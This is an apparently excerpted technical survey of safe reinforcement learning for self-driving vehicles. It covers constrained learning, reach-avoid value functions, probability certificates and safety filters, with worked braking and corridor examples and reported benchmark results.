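Much recent work combines human data with self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies trained only for reward drift away from human behaviour and may not coordinate safely with people, so it anchors them to a reference model of human driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trains policies directly on images, contrasts the fixed, narrow range of human demonstrations with the experience agents generate by pursuing an objective. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that adding an imitation term to the reward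 ties the policy to the recorded drives and keeps self-play from exploring beyond them.

Training a policy to drive like a human may take less human data than it seemed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) start from a minimal reward for reaching the goal safely and add a term that keeps the policy close to human driving. They use 30 minutes of recordings, where comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours, and train the policy in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card. They report that it coordinates with recorded human drivers it has not met before. Half an hour of ordinary driving will almost certainly contain no crash, so while the recordings can teach the policy who usually gives way, the penalty for a collision still has to come from the reward, unless the designer sets a limit on collisions instead,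 as in constrained training.

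## Can a policy learn to reach the goal and stay safe without trading one for the other?

With a weighted reward, the designer has to guess which collision penalty will produce an acceptable collision rate. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the acceptable rate and the training algorithm finds the penalty. Reach-avoid reinforcement learning replaces the weighted sum of goal reward and collision penalty with the outcome measure that Fisac and colleagues defined, which is zero or less only if the vehicle reaches the goal without colliding first.

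### A limit instead of a penalty

A constrained learner solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the average total reward of policy π, J_C is its average total cost and d is the limit. If the cost is 1 for a drive with a collision and 0 for any other, d = 0.02 allows collisions in 2% of drives. The usual algorithm trains the policy to maximise J_R − λJ_C and adjusts the multiplier λ after each round:

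λ ← max{0, λ + η(J_C − d)}

The multiplier acts as the penalty C did in the weighted reward. It rises while the policy collides more often than the limit allows and falls when the policy collides less often. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed this as the standard approach to safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error while avoiding harmful mistakes. OpenAI, which published the work, described the advantage this way: "we pick outcomes, and let algorithms figure out the trade-offs" (quoted by Packt Hub).

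The policy still trades collisions for progress up to the limit. Suppose a vehicle can drive boldly, covering 10 km per drive and colliding in 5% of drives, or carefully, covering 6.2 km and colliding in 1%. With a limit of 2%, the best solution is to drive boldly on a random quarter of drives and carefully on the rest. The vehicle then averages 7.15 km per drive and collides in exactly 2% of drives. The limit applies only to the average collision rate. If one drive in 50 passes through a difficult junction, a policy that crashes there every time and nowhere else still meets the limit.

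Setting the limit d to zero would rule out every collision, but J_C − d could then never be negative, so the penalty weight λ could never fall. Each collision during training would raise it permanently, until standing still scored best. The algorithm also has to estimate J_C from a finite number of drives, and even 1,000 drives without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of 0.3%.

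### Why the multiplier can oscillate

In the example, bold driving covers 3.8 km more per drive and causes 0.04 more collisions, so it scores higher when λ is below 3.8/0.04 = 95. Suppose η is 1,000 and the policy always switches to the style that scores higher. Each round of bold driving then raises λ by 30, and each round of careful driving lowers it by 10. Starting from 0, λ rises to 120 in four rounds, and the policy becomes careful. Three rounds of careful driving lower λ to 90, the policy becomes bold again, and the cycle repeats.

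Over a full cycle, the collision rate averages exactly 2%, but no single policy in the cycle has that rate. A designer who stops training at a random point in the cycle has a one-in-four chance of keeping the bold policy. With η = 100, the swings in λ are smaller, but the first bold phase lasts 32 rounds instead of four.

A neural policy changes gradually, which adds a delay. The multiplier keeps rising until the collision rate has fallen to the limit, so it peaks just as the policy becomes careful enough. The policy then becomes too careful.

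OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. The release gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. In the goal tasks, a robot drives to a marked place among hazards, and the simulator moves the mark each time the robot reaches it. The goal therefore stays still while the robot pursues it and changes only when a new one is set, as with waypoints. Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium, also reports reward and cost separately.

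Ray and colleagues expected training to move from simulators into the real world, where collisions would cause harm. The self-play policies described earlier learned entirely in simulation, so only their collision rate after training matters.

### An equation for reaching and avoiding

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) train a single policy on the combined outcome of reaching the goal and staying safe, because training a separate policy for each would not be enough. If an obstacle blocks the only route, a vehicle can reach the goal by driving through the obstacle or stay safe by stopping, but it can't do both. As before, l is negative inside the goal and g is positive in a collision. The combined outcome is the larger of l on arrival and the highest g up to then, for the arrival time that makes the result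 smallest.

To turn this into a rule that a computer can learn, consider a vehicle in state s that moves next to s′. If the arrival time is now, the outcome is max{l(s), g(s)}. If it is later, the outcome is the larger of g(s) and the outcome from s′ onwards. The smaller of these two results is max{g(s), min{l(s), outcome from s′}}. If the vehicle chooses the best action u at every step, its best outcome V therefore satisfies

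V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V(s′) } }

This is the discrete-time version of the continuous-time equation, and it can have more than one solution. For a vehicle that can never leave its parking space, with l = 1 and g = −1, it reduces to V = max{−1, min{1, V}}, which holds for every V from −1 to 1. The correct value is 1, since the vehicle never arrives. But an algorithm that started with a guess of −1 would stay there and classify the parked vehicle as successful.

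Hsu and colleagues solve this by assuming that the episode continues after each step with probability γ and otherwise ends there, with outcome max{l(s), g(s)}:

V_γ(s) = (1 − γ)·max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ·max{ g(s), min{ l(s), min over u of V_γ(s′) } }

For the parked vehicle, this gives V = (1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is V = 1. In general, applying the update to any two guesses shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same solution from any starting guess. Hsu and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value for each state-action pair and updates it by trial and error, also converges under the usual conditions.

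### Five cells by hand

A corridor has five cells, with the hazard in cell 1 and the goal in cell 5. The vehicle moves one cell left or right at each step. The function l is −1 in the goal and 1 elsewhere, and g is 1 in the hazard and −1 elsewhere. The table starts from a guess of max{l, g}, with γ = 0.9.

| | Cell 1 (hazard) | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
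| After 1 update | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.80 | −1 |
| After 2 updates | 1 | 1 | −0.62 | −0.80 | −1 |
| After 3 updates | 1 | −0.46 | −0.62 | −0.80 | −1 |

In cell 4, the best next value is −1, so the first update gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The values stop changing after the third update. Cells 2 to 5 have negative values, so the vehicle can reach the goal safely from all of them, and the best action is always to move right. A cell that is n moves from the goal has the value 1 − 2γⁿ.

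Suppose that a door in the hazard cell leads straight to the goal. With a reward of −0.05 per step and −1 per collision, the route through the hazard would score higher whenever it saved more than 20 steps. In the reach-avoid equation, cell 1 keeps the value 1 even if the vehicle later reaches the goal, because the equation takes the maximum with g. The safe route has a value below 1 however long it is, so the vehicle takes it.

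This ordering protects the vehicle only where a safe route exists. If a wall blocks the way to cell 5, a vehicle in cell 2 gets an outcome of 1 whether it waits or drives into the hazard. If l measures distance, a crash can score better than waiting. A vehicle that waits 6 m from the goal has an outcome of 6, while one that approaches to within 3 m and then crashes has an outcome of 3. So in states with positive values, the designer needs another rule, such as a policy trained only to avoid collisions.

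### What discounting does to the guarantee

Without discounting, cells 2 to 4 would all have the value −1. Discounting raises their values because it allows for the episode ending before the vehicle arrives. Hsu and colleagues prove that the resulting error is always cautious, since every state with V_γ ≤ 0 belongs to the true reach-avoid set. Under mild conditions, the states that discounting wrongly excludes are included as γ approaches 1.

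With γ = 0.7, cells 4, 3 and 2 have values of −0.40, 0.02 and 0.31, so cells 3 and 2 drop out of the certified set, although moving right is still the best action there. With these choices of l and g, a state is certified only if γⁿ is at least one half. For γ = 0.99, that allows 68 steps, or 6.8 s at ten steps a second, which is just enough for the 5.7 s merge on the entrance ramp. For γ = 0.999, it allows 692 steps, or 69 s.

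### Probability certificates

In a slippery corridor, a vehicle that tries to move right may slide left instead. If this happens in 10% of moves, no policy can be certain of reaching the goal from cells 2 to 4, so the question becomes how likely it is. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define a certificate as a function that never exceeds the true probability of reaching the goal safely under a given policy. With the values of l and g used above, one such certificate comes from the equation

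V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), γ × average of V(s′) } }

Where V is negative, the probability of success is at least −V. The table applies this bound to a vehicle that always tries to move right in the slippery corridor.

| | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 88.9% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Certified with γ = 0.99 | 74.9% | 95.2% | 98.5% |
| Certified with γ = 0.9 | 52.4% | 75.9% | 87.8% |

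The certified figures are too low partly because a success after T steps counts only γ^T. A crash also counts as +1, so it cancels out a success when it should add nothing. On long tasks, the discounting has the larger effect. With γ = 0.999, the value used in Pan and colleagues' experiments, a goal 1,000 steps away gets a certificate of at most 37%, even if the vehicle is sure to reach it. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the certified figure by the average of γ^T over successful runs. This gives a more realistic estimate, but it is no longer a certified bound.

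Pan and colleagues use the estimate to train policies that should reach the goal safely with at least a chosen probability p while minimizing a quantity such as energy use. Reaching the goal and avoiding hazards are both part of the constraint, so the policy should save energy only once it meets that probability. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) had already posed this problem without random disturbances. It argued that combining all the aims in a weighted sum leads to worse policies, and proposed a method called RC-PPO.

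In states where the estimate is below p, Pan and colleagues' algorithm tries only to raise the probability of success. In other states, it also tries to lower the cost. If the two changes to the network conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that works against the other.

The method was tested on five simulated tasks with p = 0.5. The table shows how often the policy reached the goal on two of them after the same amount of training.

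| Task | RC-PPO | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, a Safety Gym task | 62.3% | 78.5% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 74.0% | 88.7% |

On PointGoal, Pan and colleagues' method had an average energy cost of 61.5, compared with 108.3 for RC-PPO and 236.2 for a weighted sum. Two constrained methods also had fairly low costs, but often because the robot stayed somewhere safe and never finished the task. Pan and colleagues had set the cost limit for the constrained methods to their own method's average, and this demanding limit may explain some of the unfinished runs.

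They also varied p on a one-legged hopping robot with 10% noise in its actions. With p = 0, the robot hardly moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates and moderate cost, while values of 0.8 or more raised the cost sharply with little further gain. Even in the better PointGoal result, more than one run in five fell short of the goal, which is far too many for a car.

### Learning the probability directly

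Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, avoid discounting by learning the probability itself. Their value is 1 in the goal and 0 in a collision. Everywhere else, each observed move from s to s′ shifts the current estimate slightly towards the estimate at s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(V(s′) − V(s))

Suppose the estimate for cell 4 is 0.5 and α is 0.1. If the vehicle moves into the goal, the estimate rises to 0.55. The exact solution for the slippery corridor is the top row of the certificate table. The method needs no model of the vehicle or of the disturbances, but it only evaluates an existing policy. It also assumes that every run eventually ends in the goal or in a failure. If the vehicle can stay parked forever, this assumption fails and the equation again has many solutions.

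In one test, a simulated drone had to overtake a rival and reach a gate first without entering the rival's airflow, while the rival's acceleration varied randomly. Fontanari and colleagues checked their method's predictions by running the policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states and counting a state as successful if the policy succeeded in at least 99% of those runs. Their method missed fewer dangerous states than one that assumed worst-case disturbances. When they adjusted the worst-case method to miss fewer, it raised false alarms in more than 6% of cases.

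On the hopping robot, their method gave almost no false alarms. Its median rate of missed dangers was about 4% lower than the worst-case method's. However, their method took 8.5 hours to compute, compared with 6 minutes for the worst-case method, mainly because it used far more simulated data.

A version that learned only from falls, with no goal, classified every state as unsafe because nothing in its training data ever raised its estimate of a state's safety. So the goal is useful even to a designer who cares only about safety, since reaching it marks a run as a success.

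The estimates were less reliable when the robot used them to decide when to switch from a fast policy to a more careful one. It started from states with a predicted success rate above 99%, but succeeded in only 97.2% of runs at the noise level used in training. Fontanari and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the fast policy, which took the robot into states unlike those in the training data. Without switching, the robot succeeded in 90.8% of runs.

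### Adding the equations of motion

If the designer knows how the vehicle moves, the network can learn from the corresponding differential equation as well as from simulated drives. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, first tried this on a point that moves along a line at a speed of up to 1 while random noise pushes it about. It has 2 units of time to reach x = 2. With τ for the time remaining, the best probability of success satisfies

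∂V/∂τ = |∂V/∂x| + ½ ∂²V/∂x²

A physics-informed network is trained to reduce the error in this equation at sampled points. But any constant V satisfies the equation, because all its derivatives are zero. Only the boundary conditions, which require V to be 1 at the target and 0 when time runs out elsewhere, rule out a constant. In six of ten training runs, the purely physics-informed method produced a nearly trivial solution and a poor policy. The errors in the equation and at the boundary were no larger in those runs than in the four successful ones, so the errors alone would not have revealed the problem.

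Hoshino and Nakahira therefore begin with ordinary reinforcement learning, which ties the values to what happens in simulated drives, and then phase in the differential equation. All ten runs found a nearly optimal policy. Their values were about as accurate as those from the successful physics-informed runs and more accurate than those from reinforcement learning alone.

They then applied the method to a drifting car. The model includes steering, sideways tyre forces, road friction and position relative to a path, and it has eight dimensions, counting the remaining time. The car had to reach a steady drift without leaving the road or spinning. Over all test states, the mean squared error in the predicted probability was 0.0586, compared with 0.0657 for the policy that training started from. The improvement is small, and 0.0586 still corresponds to a typical error of 24 percentage points.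 The new method was more accurate in states far from the ones the car usually visited, but less accurate close to them.

### When some conditions have no solution

A car is 40 m behind another and approaching it at 20 m/s. If the car ahead holds its speed, the following car must brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid a collision. This is possible on a dry road but not on ice that allows only 1 m/s². An algorithm that always trained on the worst conditions would choose the icy road every time, where every policy fails, and would learn nothing about the cases it could solve. Random sampling would include solvable cases, but might seldom choose the difficult ones.

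*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns which conditions are solvable while it trains the policy. Without random disturbances, one safe run proves that a condition is solvable, but a failed run may only mean that the policy is still poor. The method therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of recent runs and conditions that some earlier policy has solved. If 90% of the examples of a solved condition come from this record of earlier successes, its score should stay at 0.9 or more even when the current policy always fails. A condition that no policy can solve should score zero.

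Training then combines ordinary random conditions with conditions that the classifier rates as unsolvable, in case the policy can now solve them, and solvable ones where the policy is doing badly. In a driving test, the ego vehicle rarely had to overtake through a narrow gap, but the method sampled this situation often enough for the policy to learn it. A policy trained with another sampling method crashed.

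Across the simulated tasks, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of difficult starting conditions than the best existing method. They counted a condition as solvable if any of the tested methods solved it, so the figure doesn't show how many solvable conditions every method missed. The tasks only required avoiding failure, so a policy could succeed without making progress toward a goal.

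### Which guarantees survive a neural network

Hsu and colleagues' guarantee applies to the exact solution of the discounted equation. If a network satisfies that equation to within ε in every state, its values are within ε/(1 − γ) of the exact ones. For ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the error is at most 0.1, so the designer could trust any state with a value of −0.1 or less. In the corridor example, this would shorten the certified range from 68 steps to 59. With the same ε and γ = 0.999, the error could be as large as 1, and no state outside the goal could be certified. A γ closer to 1 therefore makes the exact solution less cautious but increases the possible error in the network's values.

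In practice, designers can measure ε only at sampled states. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the trained network as untrusted and have a supervisory controller check its outputs while the vehicle moves.

The probability bound from Pan and colleagues also holds only for an exact solution. They prove that training converges to a policy that is locally optimal for their approximate objective, so the finished policy may still fail to meet the probability p. So and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence theory may not apply to the networks they train.

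Hoshino and Nakahira's error bound applies to a trained network if the network satisfies the differential equation and boundary conditions with small error and the functions involved are smooth enough. The bound also assumes that random disturbances affect every component of the state. In the drifting model, road friction is part of the state but stays constant during each run, so the bound does not strictly cover that example.

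Repeated simulation is a direct test of the finished network, as in Fontanari and colleagues' 4,000 runs per state, but the result is statistical and covers only the states tested. Formal verification can cover a whole region of states. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2023) describes the first method to give formal reach-avoid guarantees at a chosen probability over unlimited time. Such a guarantee applies to a neural network only if the verifier also checks the network's values between sample points.

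The tests also differ in how closely they resemble a car with a moving goal.

| Work | Vehicle or robot | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | Point in a plane, lunar lander | Fixed region |
| Pan and colleagues | Point robot, aircraft, pendulum, legged robots | Fixed region |
| Fontanari and colleagues | Racing drones, hopping robot | Fixed gate, to be reached before a moving rival |
| Hoshino and Nakahira | Drifting car | Steady drift along a path |
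| So and colleagues | Cars, aircraft, lander, legged robots | None |

The drifting car's goal moves along the road, but it is a fixed region in the equations because they express the car's position relative to the path. A gap in traffic could be treated the same way if the state included the gap's speed and length. The other drivers' accelerations would then be disturbances, and the training would have to include gaps that close.

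## Can a safety filter correct a learned driver without stopping it?

A neural network that drove well in training can still output a dangerous action in a state that nobody tested. A safety filter between the network and the vehicle's controls passes safe actions and changes or replaces the others, so the designer doesn't have to prove anything about the network. But the filter's only task is to keep the vehicle safe, and the simplest way to do that is to stop the vehicle.

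### Checking that a way out remains

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, survey the existing designs and find the same three parts in all of them. The fallback is a manoeuvre that keeps the vehicle safe, such as braking in lane. The monitor tests whether the fallback would still work after the proposed action. The intervention scheme determines which action the vehicle takes if the test fails. At every control step, the filter goes through this loop:

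1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates where that action would take the vehicle and tests whether the fallback would keep it safe from there.
3. If the test succeeds, the vehicle carries out the action. If it fails, the filter changes the action or replaces it with the fallback.

The proof of safety is by induction. Suppose the fallback works from the starting state. The filter accepts only actions after which the fallback still works, and the fallback's own next action is always one of them. The fallback therefore works from every later state, whatever the policy proposes, though the vehicle may never need to use it.

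On the entrance ramp, where the fallback was to brake at 4 m/s², a filter would have rejected further acceleration from 2.8 s onwards.

A perfect filter overrides an action only if that action would take the vehicle out of the largest possible safe set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac show that a policy behind such a filter can pursue its goal without considering safety and still achieve the best performance that safety allows. But computing the largest set requires a grid, which they consider practical for at most six continuous state variables. Most filters therefore use a smaller set and override some safe actions.

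### Three designs

A switching filter uses a safe set that the designer computed in advance. It passes the policy's action if the next state is in the set and otherwise applies the fallback. The prediction-based reachability method described earlier worked this way.

The second design keeps the barrier condition of the cruise-control program but drops its goal constraint. The goal enters only through the policy's proposal, and the quadratic program finds the permitted action closest to that proposal:

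minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The third design, model predictive shielding, does not need a large precomputed set. At each step it simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback, until the vehicle reaches a state where it can stay safe, such as a standstill. If the simulation ends safely, the filter passes the action. A related design, the predictive safety filter, searches for a new escape trajectory at each step instead of testing a fixed manoeuvre.

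### One braking decision

Suppose the ego vehicle is following another car at 20 m/s, 30 m behind it. The car ahead starts to slow at 2 m/s², but the learned policy keeps proposing to hold 20 m/s. Both cars can brake at up to 5 m/s². The filter acts every 0.1 s and allows for the possibility that the car ahead will brake fully at any moment.

If both cars braked fully now, the gap between them after they stopped would be

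h = D + v_L²/10 − v²/10

where D is the present gap, v_L the speed of the car ahead and v the speed of the ego vehicle. At first h is 30 m. It shrinks as the car ahead slows down.

In the worst case, another 0.1 s at 20 m/s reduces h by 2 m, so the switching filter passes the proposal as long as h is at least 2 m. h is 2.9 m at 2.8 s but only 1.8 m at 2.9 s, so the filter then brakes fully. The simulating filter also acts at 2.9 s, because its simulation shows that the vehicle would stop 0.2 m too far along if braking began one step later.

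For the quadratic program we take α(h) = 2h. The barrier condition then becomes

a ≤ 5(2h/v − 1)

At 20 m/s, this lets the vehicle hold its speed only while h is at least 10 m, so the filter starts braking at 2.2 s, gently at first.

| Filter | First intervention (s) | Gap at that moment (m) | Initial braking (m/s²) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching at the edge of the safe set | 2.9 | 21.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
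| Quadratic program | 2.2 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Simulated fallback, braking at 5 m/s² | 2.9 | 21.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Simulated fallback, braking at 3 m/s² | 0.2 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When the filter intervenes depends heavily on the fallback manoeuvre it simulates. In the last row, where that manoeuvre brakes at only 3 m/s², the filter intervenes almost as soon as the car ahead begins to slow.

The filter's assumption about the car ahead matters just as much. If the simulation assumed that the car ahead would keep slowing at 2 m/s², a filter with full braking as its fallback would not intervene until 4.2 s, when the gap was 12.4 m. If the car ahead then braked fully, the ego vehicle would hit it at a relative speed of 8.4 m/s.

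*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) compares similar designs for a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at 6 m/s, with the same braking limit. The switching filter starts braking 3.6 m from the obstacle, and the quadratic program starts at 6.6 m. The predictive safety filter brakes about as late as the switching filter. It looks 1.5 s ahead and must find a trajectory that ends at standstill within that time, so it can only handle speeds up to 7.5 m/s. At 20 m/s it would have to look 4 s ahead, which would require more computation at every step.

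### When the policy keeps pressing

In the braking example, the car ahead is slowing less sharply than the switching filter assumes. After 0.1 s of full braking, h is back to 2.6 m and the filter passes the policy's proposal to hold speed. One step later, h is too small again. The filter commands full braking at 2.9, 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5 s and no braking at the steps in between. Engineers call this rapid switching chatter. Real brakes could not follow such commands properly, and the passengers would feel the repeated braking.

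A designer can reduce chatter by applying the fallback for longer each time, but Hess and colleagues point out that the policy then controls less of the drive. The quadratic program avoids the problem here by braking partially.

A smoother filter still has no plan for reaching the goal. Suppose the policy on the entrance ramp keeps proposing acceleration after 2.8 s. The end of the ramp doesn't move, so only full braking keeps the fallback available. A switching filter brakes at 4 m/s² for 6.5 s and leaves the vehicle at rest at the end of the ramp, where it needs a much longer gap to merge. A planner that predicted this stop could have slowed the vehicle earlier and aimed for a later gap. Hsu, Hu and Fisac recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A filter based on a quadratic program can also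 cause the kind of deadlock described earlier.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) combines the second and third designs. Its filter simulates every vehicle braking to a standstill along its route and finds the smallest clearance at any point in the simulation. It then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies a barrier condition on that clearance. Because the simulation continues until every vehicle has stopped, the filter always has a permitted action, even with limited brakes. One-step barrier filters can be left with no permitted action, as the cruise-control example showed.

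### What the guarantee assumes

A filter can work as designed and still allow a collision if its model of the vehicle is wrong. Suppose a wet road limits the ego vehicle's brakes to 4 m/s², while the filter assumes 5. At 2.9 s the filter applies the brakes, just as the car ahead, which has better tyres, brakes at 5 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 50 m to stop but has only 41.8 m, so it hits the other car at 8 m/s.

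Hess and colleagues relate such failures to the standards that engineers use for safety-critical machinery. These standards break the rate of severe harm into four factors:

rate of harm = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

R is how often the system behaves hazardously, P₁ the probability that this leads to a critical event, P₂ the probability that the system can't control the event, and P₃ the probability that severe harm follows. A filter reduces P₂. For example, suppose the policy behaves hazardously once every 100 hours, and the three probabilities are 1 in 10, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10. Severe harm then occurs once every 200,000 hours. A filter with perfect information could reduce P₂ to zero. But if the sensors miss the other road user in one critical event out of 1,000, P₂ can't fall below 1 in 1,000, and severe harm still occurs once every 10 million hours.

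Hess and colleagues warn that proving the safe set correct can take as much work as validating the controller it protects. The designer still has to identify the hazards and the conditions in which the vehicle may drive.

A filter can allow for some gaps in perception. If the vehicle treats unobserved space as occupied, and can always stop within the free space it has observed, it will not hit anything stationary. Hsu, Hu and Fisac prove this for an unmapped environment in which nothing else moves. In traffic, other road users can enter the free space after the vehicle has observed it.

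A barrier function needs positions and speeds, which a camera image doesn't give directly. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, train a neural network to copy a barrier-based filter that gets every position from a simulator. The network receives three recent camera images, the robot's speed and the proposed action, and outputs a corrected action. The simulator-based filter accounts for a person only if they appear in at least one of the three images, since the network could not learn to avoid someone it had no information about.

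Because corrections are rare, the network could score well in training by passing almost every action unchanged. Yoo and colleagues counter this by also training it to detect whether a person is in view. They report fewer collisions and more completed tasks on a real wheeled robot among moving people. However, the original filter's proof does not apply to the copy, so these results are the only evidence that it works.

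### Training with and without the filter

When a filter replaces the action of a policy trained without one, the vehicle slows or turns differently and may enter states that the training did not cover. *FAITH* (2026) measured this effect on simulated systems other than cars, and reports that omitting the filter's corrections from training lowered the policy's task score because the policy had not adapted to them. Safety also fell slightly.

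The obvious remedy is to train the policy with the filter in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) analyses three ways to do this and notes that the policy then learns on the same filtered system it will later control. The filter can also prevent crashes during training, so a real robot can learn without damaging itself. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same filter during and after training. The robots in that study learned to avoid unnecessary overrides.

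*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that strict safety constraints during training need not make the final policy worse, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. A policy that trains and drives with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one that took the safety constraints into account from the start. The result holds in the limit of long training, so it doesn't show how quickly a real policy reaches that performance.

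Training with a filter can also make the policy depend on it. In the braking example, suppose one policy proposes the right braking at every step, while another proposes holding 20 m/s and leaves the braking to the quadratic program. Both vehicles move identically and earn the same reward, so training does not teach the second policy to brake. If the filter later fails, for instance because of a faulty sensor, the second policy drives into the car ahead. Xu and colleagues also point out that a policy that relies on its filter goes on proposing unsafe actions.

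*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tests whether policies can learn a safety filter's corrections well enough to drive without it. During training, most of the policies were penalized for differing from the filter's action in states close to a collision. Each policy then drove 100 episodes with the filter off. Among the policies that controlled acceleration, only the two trained without the penalty collided on the training scenes. This supports the concern that policies can come to rely on the filter, but avoiding collisions on the training scenes does not show that a policy is safe on new ones.

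Designers can also include the filter's safety measure in the reward. Hsu, Hu and Fisac describe early work by Akametalu and colleagues in which doing this made the filter intervene less often and helped learning. The designer must then choose a weight for the safety measure, so the reward again trades progress against safety in one sum. A poor choice matters less here, because the filter still prevents unsafe actions while the vehicle drives.

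### CorrectionPlanner

Most filters replace a rejected action with one that the policy did not choose. *CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead returns the rejected action to the policy and has it choose again. The planner chooses from 1,024 standard movements, each half a second long. A second network, the critic, predicts whether the chosen movement will lead to a collision within 2.5 s. If it predicts one, the planner adds the movement to a list of rejected proposals and uses that list to choose again, up to five times.

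The critic is a trained classifier and does not test whether a fallback exists. If the planner runs out of attempts, the vehicle carries out the last proposal even if the critic rejected it. So although the method resembles a safety filter, it does not guarantee safety.

Guo and colleagues first trained the planner to imitate human drivers. They then used reinforcement learning with simulated traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle. The reward is −1 if the vehicle collides and otherwise equals its progress relative to the human driver's, capped at 1. They left out comfort and other measures partly because a reward with many terms complicates training. They kept progress because a planner can avoid many collisions by moving very slowly, which makes progress among the measures that conflict most with avoiding collisions.

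Like the benchmark scores described earlier, this reward can still favour a risky plan. A plan that makes full progress with a collision probability below 5% scores higher on average than a collision-free plan that makes 90% of the progress.

The next table compares the same trained planner with correction switched off and on. The last row shows a planner trained on nuPlan data and tested in Waymax.

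| Test | Collisions, off | Collisions, on | Progress, off | Progress, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | 2.20% | 1.68% | 95.0% | 94.2% |
| nuPlan | 2.45% | 2.04% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Trained on nuPlan, tested in Waymax | 2.93% | 2.62% | 93.6% | 92.8% |

Correction reduced progress by less than one percentage point in every test. It prevented 24% of collisions in Waymax and 17% in nuPlan, but only 11% in scenes from a different dataset, where the planner collided most often. GIGAFLOW's self-play policy collided in about 0.4% of Waymax scenarios without a correction step, although the two tests may have used different settings.

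Rejecting unsafe proposals helped much less when the planner drew again from the same probabilities without using the list. The Waymax collision rate was then 2.09%. Guo and colleagues explain that the new proposals tend to resemble the rejected one. This is another way a policy can keep proposing actions that its filter rejects, and giving the policy the critic's earlier rejections reduces the problem.

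### The price of an early warning

The critic scores each movement and rejects those above a threshold the designer chooses. The table shows the results in Waymax with up to five corrections per step.

| Threshold | Share of collisions detected | Share of warnings that were correct | Average warning time (s) | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 31% | 87% | 1.0 | 2.00% | 94.7% |
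| 0.75 | 74% | 68% | 2.1 | 1.68% | 94.2% |
| 0.70 | 93% | 21% | 3.7 | 1.47% | 77.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 reduced the collision rate by 0.32 percentage points and progress by 0.45 points. Lowering it again, to 0.70, prevented fewer additional collisions and reduced progress by 16.7 points, because almost four out of five warnings were now false. Extending the critic's horizon from 2.5 s to 3.5 s had a similar but smaller effect, reducing collisions only from 1.68% to 1.63% and progress from 94.2% to 91.4%.

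A filter could avoid trading speed for safety by adjusting its strictness to the situation. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) makes the filter stricter when the driving policy is less confident. On small racing cars, it lapped as fast as the most permissive fixed filter in the conditions it was designed for, and was as safe as the strictest fixed filter in other conditions. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary.

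Safety filters have greatly reduced collisions in other driving tests. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), vehicles crossed a simulated intersection without traffic lights in 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, collisions occurred in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. With the filter there were none, though it also intervened in some cases that would have ended safely. Having no collisions in 100 cases is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, and collision counts don't show how long the vehicles took to cross.

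Xu and colleagues also measured travel time, comparing their filtered policies with 1,264 human drivers recorded at a roundabout. In simulation, the policies had no collisions and shortened the median travel time by 14%. Other filters tested on the same policies collided, lost their guarantee or used full braking far more often. But Xu and colleagues assume that all the automated vehicles cooperate and share their positions, speeds and routes without delay. The vehicles can then enter gaps that would be too risky if a human driver might close them.

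## What does the record of driverless cars on public roads show?

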